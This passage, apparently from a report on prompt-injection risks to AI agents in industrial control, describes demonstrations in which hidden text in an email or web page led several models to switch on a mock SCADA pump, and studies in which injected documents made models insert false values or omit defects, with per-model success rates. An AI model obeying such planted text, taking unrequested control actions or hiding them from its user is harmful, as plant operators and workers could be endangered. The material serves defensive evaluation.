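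OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim can't be compared with Anthropic's figures without a success rate, a description of the attacker and the number of attempts. A model more robust than Sol could be well behind Opus 5, level with it or ahead of it.

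These results suggest that the best models now resist embedded instructions much better than the defenders in most of the simulator studies did. They are weaker evidence of how models handle false sensor bulletins, which contain no embedded instructions. For large models, the most relevant result still comes from Xia's simulated electricity network, where Claude Opus 5.5 usually checked the meters itself and approved no unsafe requests when given false data.

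### A pump switched on by an email

Contests and system cards leave out industrial software. In 2025, a security blogger who writes as veganmosfet examined it in two demonstrations involving SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that plant operators use to monitor equipment and send it commands.

In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, veganmosfet installed a free program that lets an LLM read and change values in a Siemens SCADA product. The program ran against a mock-up of the product's interface, with no plant or Siemens installation behind it. The user asked Claude Sonnet 4 to summarise a document attached to an email, which contained text that a human reader couldn't see. Claude wrote an ordinary summary and also switched on a pump in the mock-up.

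The command needed no approval because the user had earlier told the software to accept all such requests. In the fictional story that accompanies the demonstration, the pump damages several machines, but the demonstration itself only changed the pump's value.

The second demonstration, in veganmosfet's *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, used hidden text on a web page to attack a simple home-made agent with no permission checks. Six models each switched on a mock pump at least once, although the command's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. The same text worked on four open-weight models, which ranged from 4 billion to 230 billion parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-5 needed texts written specially for them, and GPT-5 took the most effort.

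These demonstrations establish that a route existed from an email or a web page to a plant command, using a connector that anyone could download and models that were on sale at the time. A single success is enough to establish that, but it doesn't show how likely the attack was to work, and veganmosfet doesn't report how many attempts failed. The demonstrations also don't show that a pump would have started in a real plant, where user permissions or an interlock (a device that blocks unsafe combinations of actions) might have stopped the command.

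The first case also shows a risk that NRT-Bench doesn't cover, because the agent that started the pump was an office assistant with access to plant controls, not a member of a control-room crew. A connector like this one removes the usual separation between an LLM in the business network and the plant's controllers, even if nobody decided to put an LLM in charge of the plant. veganmosfet recommends removing the model's ability to write values and disabling such writes in the SCADA system. A newer model might have ignored the hidden text, but these measures don't depend on which model the engineer uses.

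### False values in technical documents

An injection can also reach a plant through the documents that people and software use to run it. The six paperwork tasks that Watson and colleagues tested include maintenance work orders, quality reports and safety data sheets for chemicals. In 3,000 trials, 65.1% of injections succeeded. The differences between models were large:

| Model | Injections that succeeded |
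|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The three models with the highest rates are small, so the overall rate of 65.1% depends heavily on which models the study included. GPT-4o's resistance also varied by attack. It followed 30% of the crude overrides but inserted the false information in every trial where it was instructed to.

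Success rates varied most by task for injections that tried to make the model leave something out. These injections succeeded 27% of the time in maintenance work orders and 78% of the time in quality-control reports, where omitting a defect could let a faulty part through.

Watson and colleagues counted successful attacks by searching the output for telltale text, which can misclassify a careful answer. In one case, Claude noticed an instruction to change a quoted price, kept the correct price and mentioned the false one in a warning. A search for the false price would count this as a successful attack unless it also checked where the price appeared. In another case, Claude flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious but leaked it by repeating it in the same sentence.

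The paper calls its Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another, so it isn't clear which version produced the 10.7% result. The described design would give 4,500 trials (six tasks, five documents, two positions, five kinds of injection, three wordings and five models), not 3,000. The documents were synthetic, partly because real ones are often confidential, and no industrial system acted on the results. The large gaps between models probably hold despite these problems, but the exact percentages may not.

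### Attacks on systems in use

Dziemian and colleagues cite several researchers who have carried out indirect prompt injections against LLM products in production, so the weakness also exists outside test environments. This work isn't evidence that an attacker has taken control of an agent running a plant, a vehicle or a medical device. Nor are the contests, the developers' tests or the pump demonstrations, because none of them involved working equipment.

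A real attack might be hard to recognise. In the 2026 contest, about a quarter to a half of the attacks that caused a harmful action, depending on the model, also passed the checks on the agent's reply, so the user would have seen little or nothing wrong. An attack that uses false facts could be even harder to identify, and investigators might record the event as a faulty sensor or an operator's mistake. If few operator agents are in service and plants don't keep the messages those agents receive, a lack of confirmed incidents would be weak evidence that the agents are safe.
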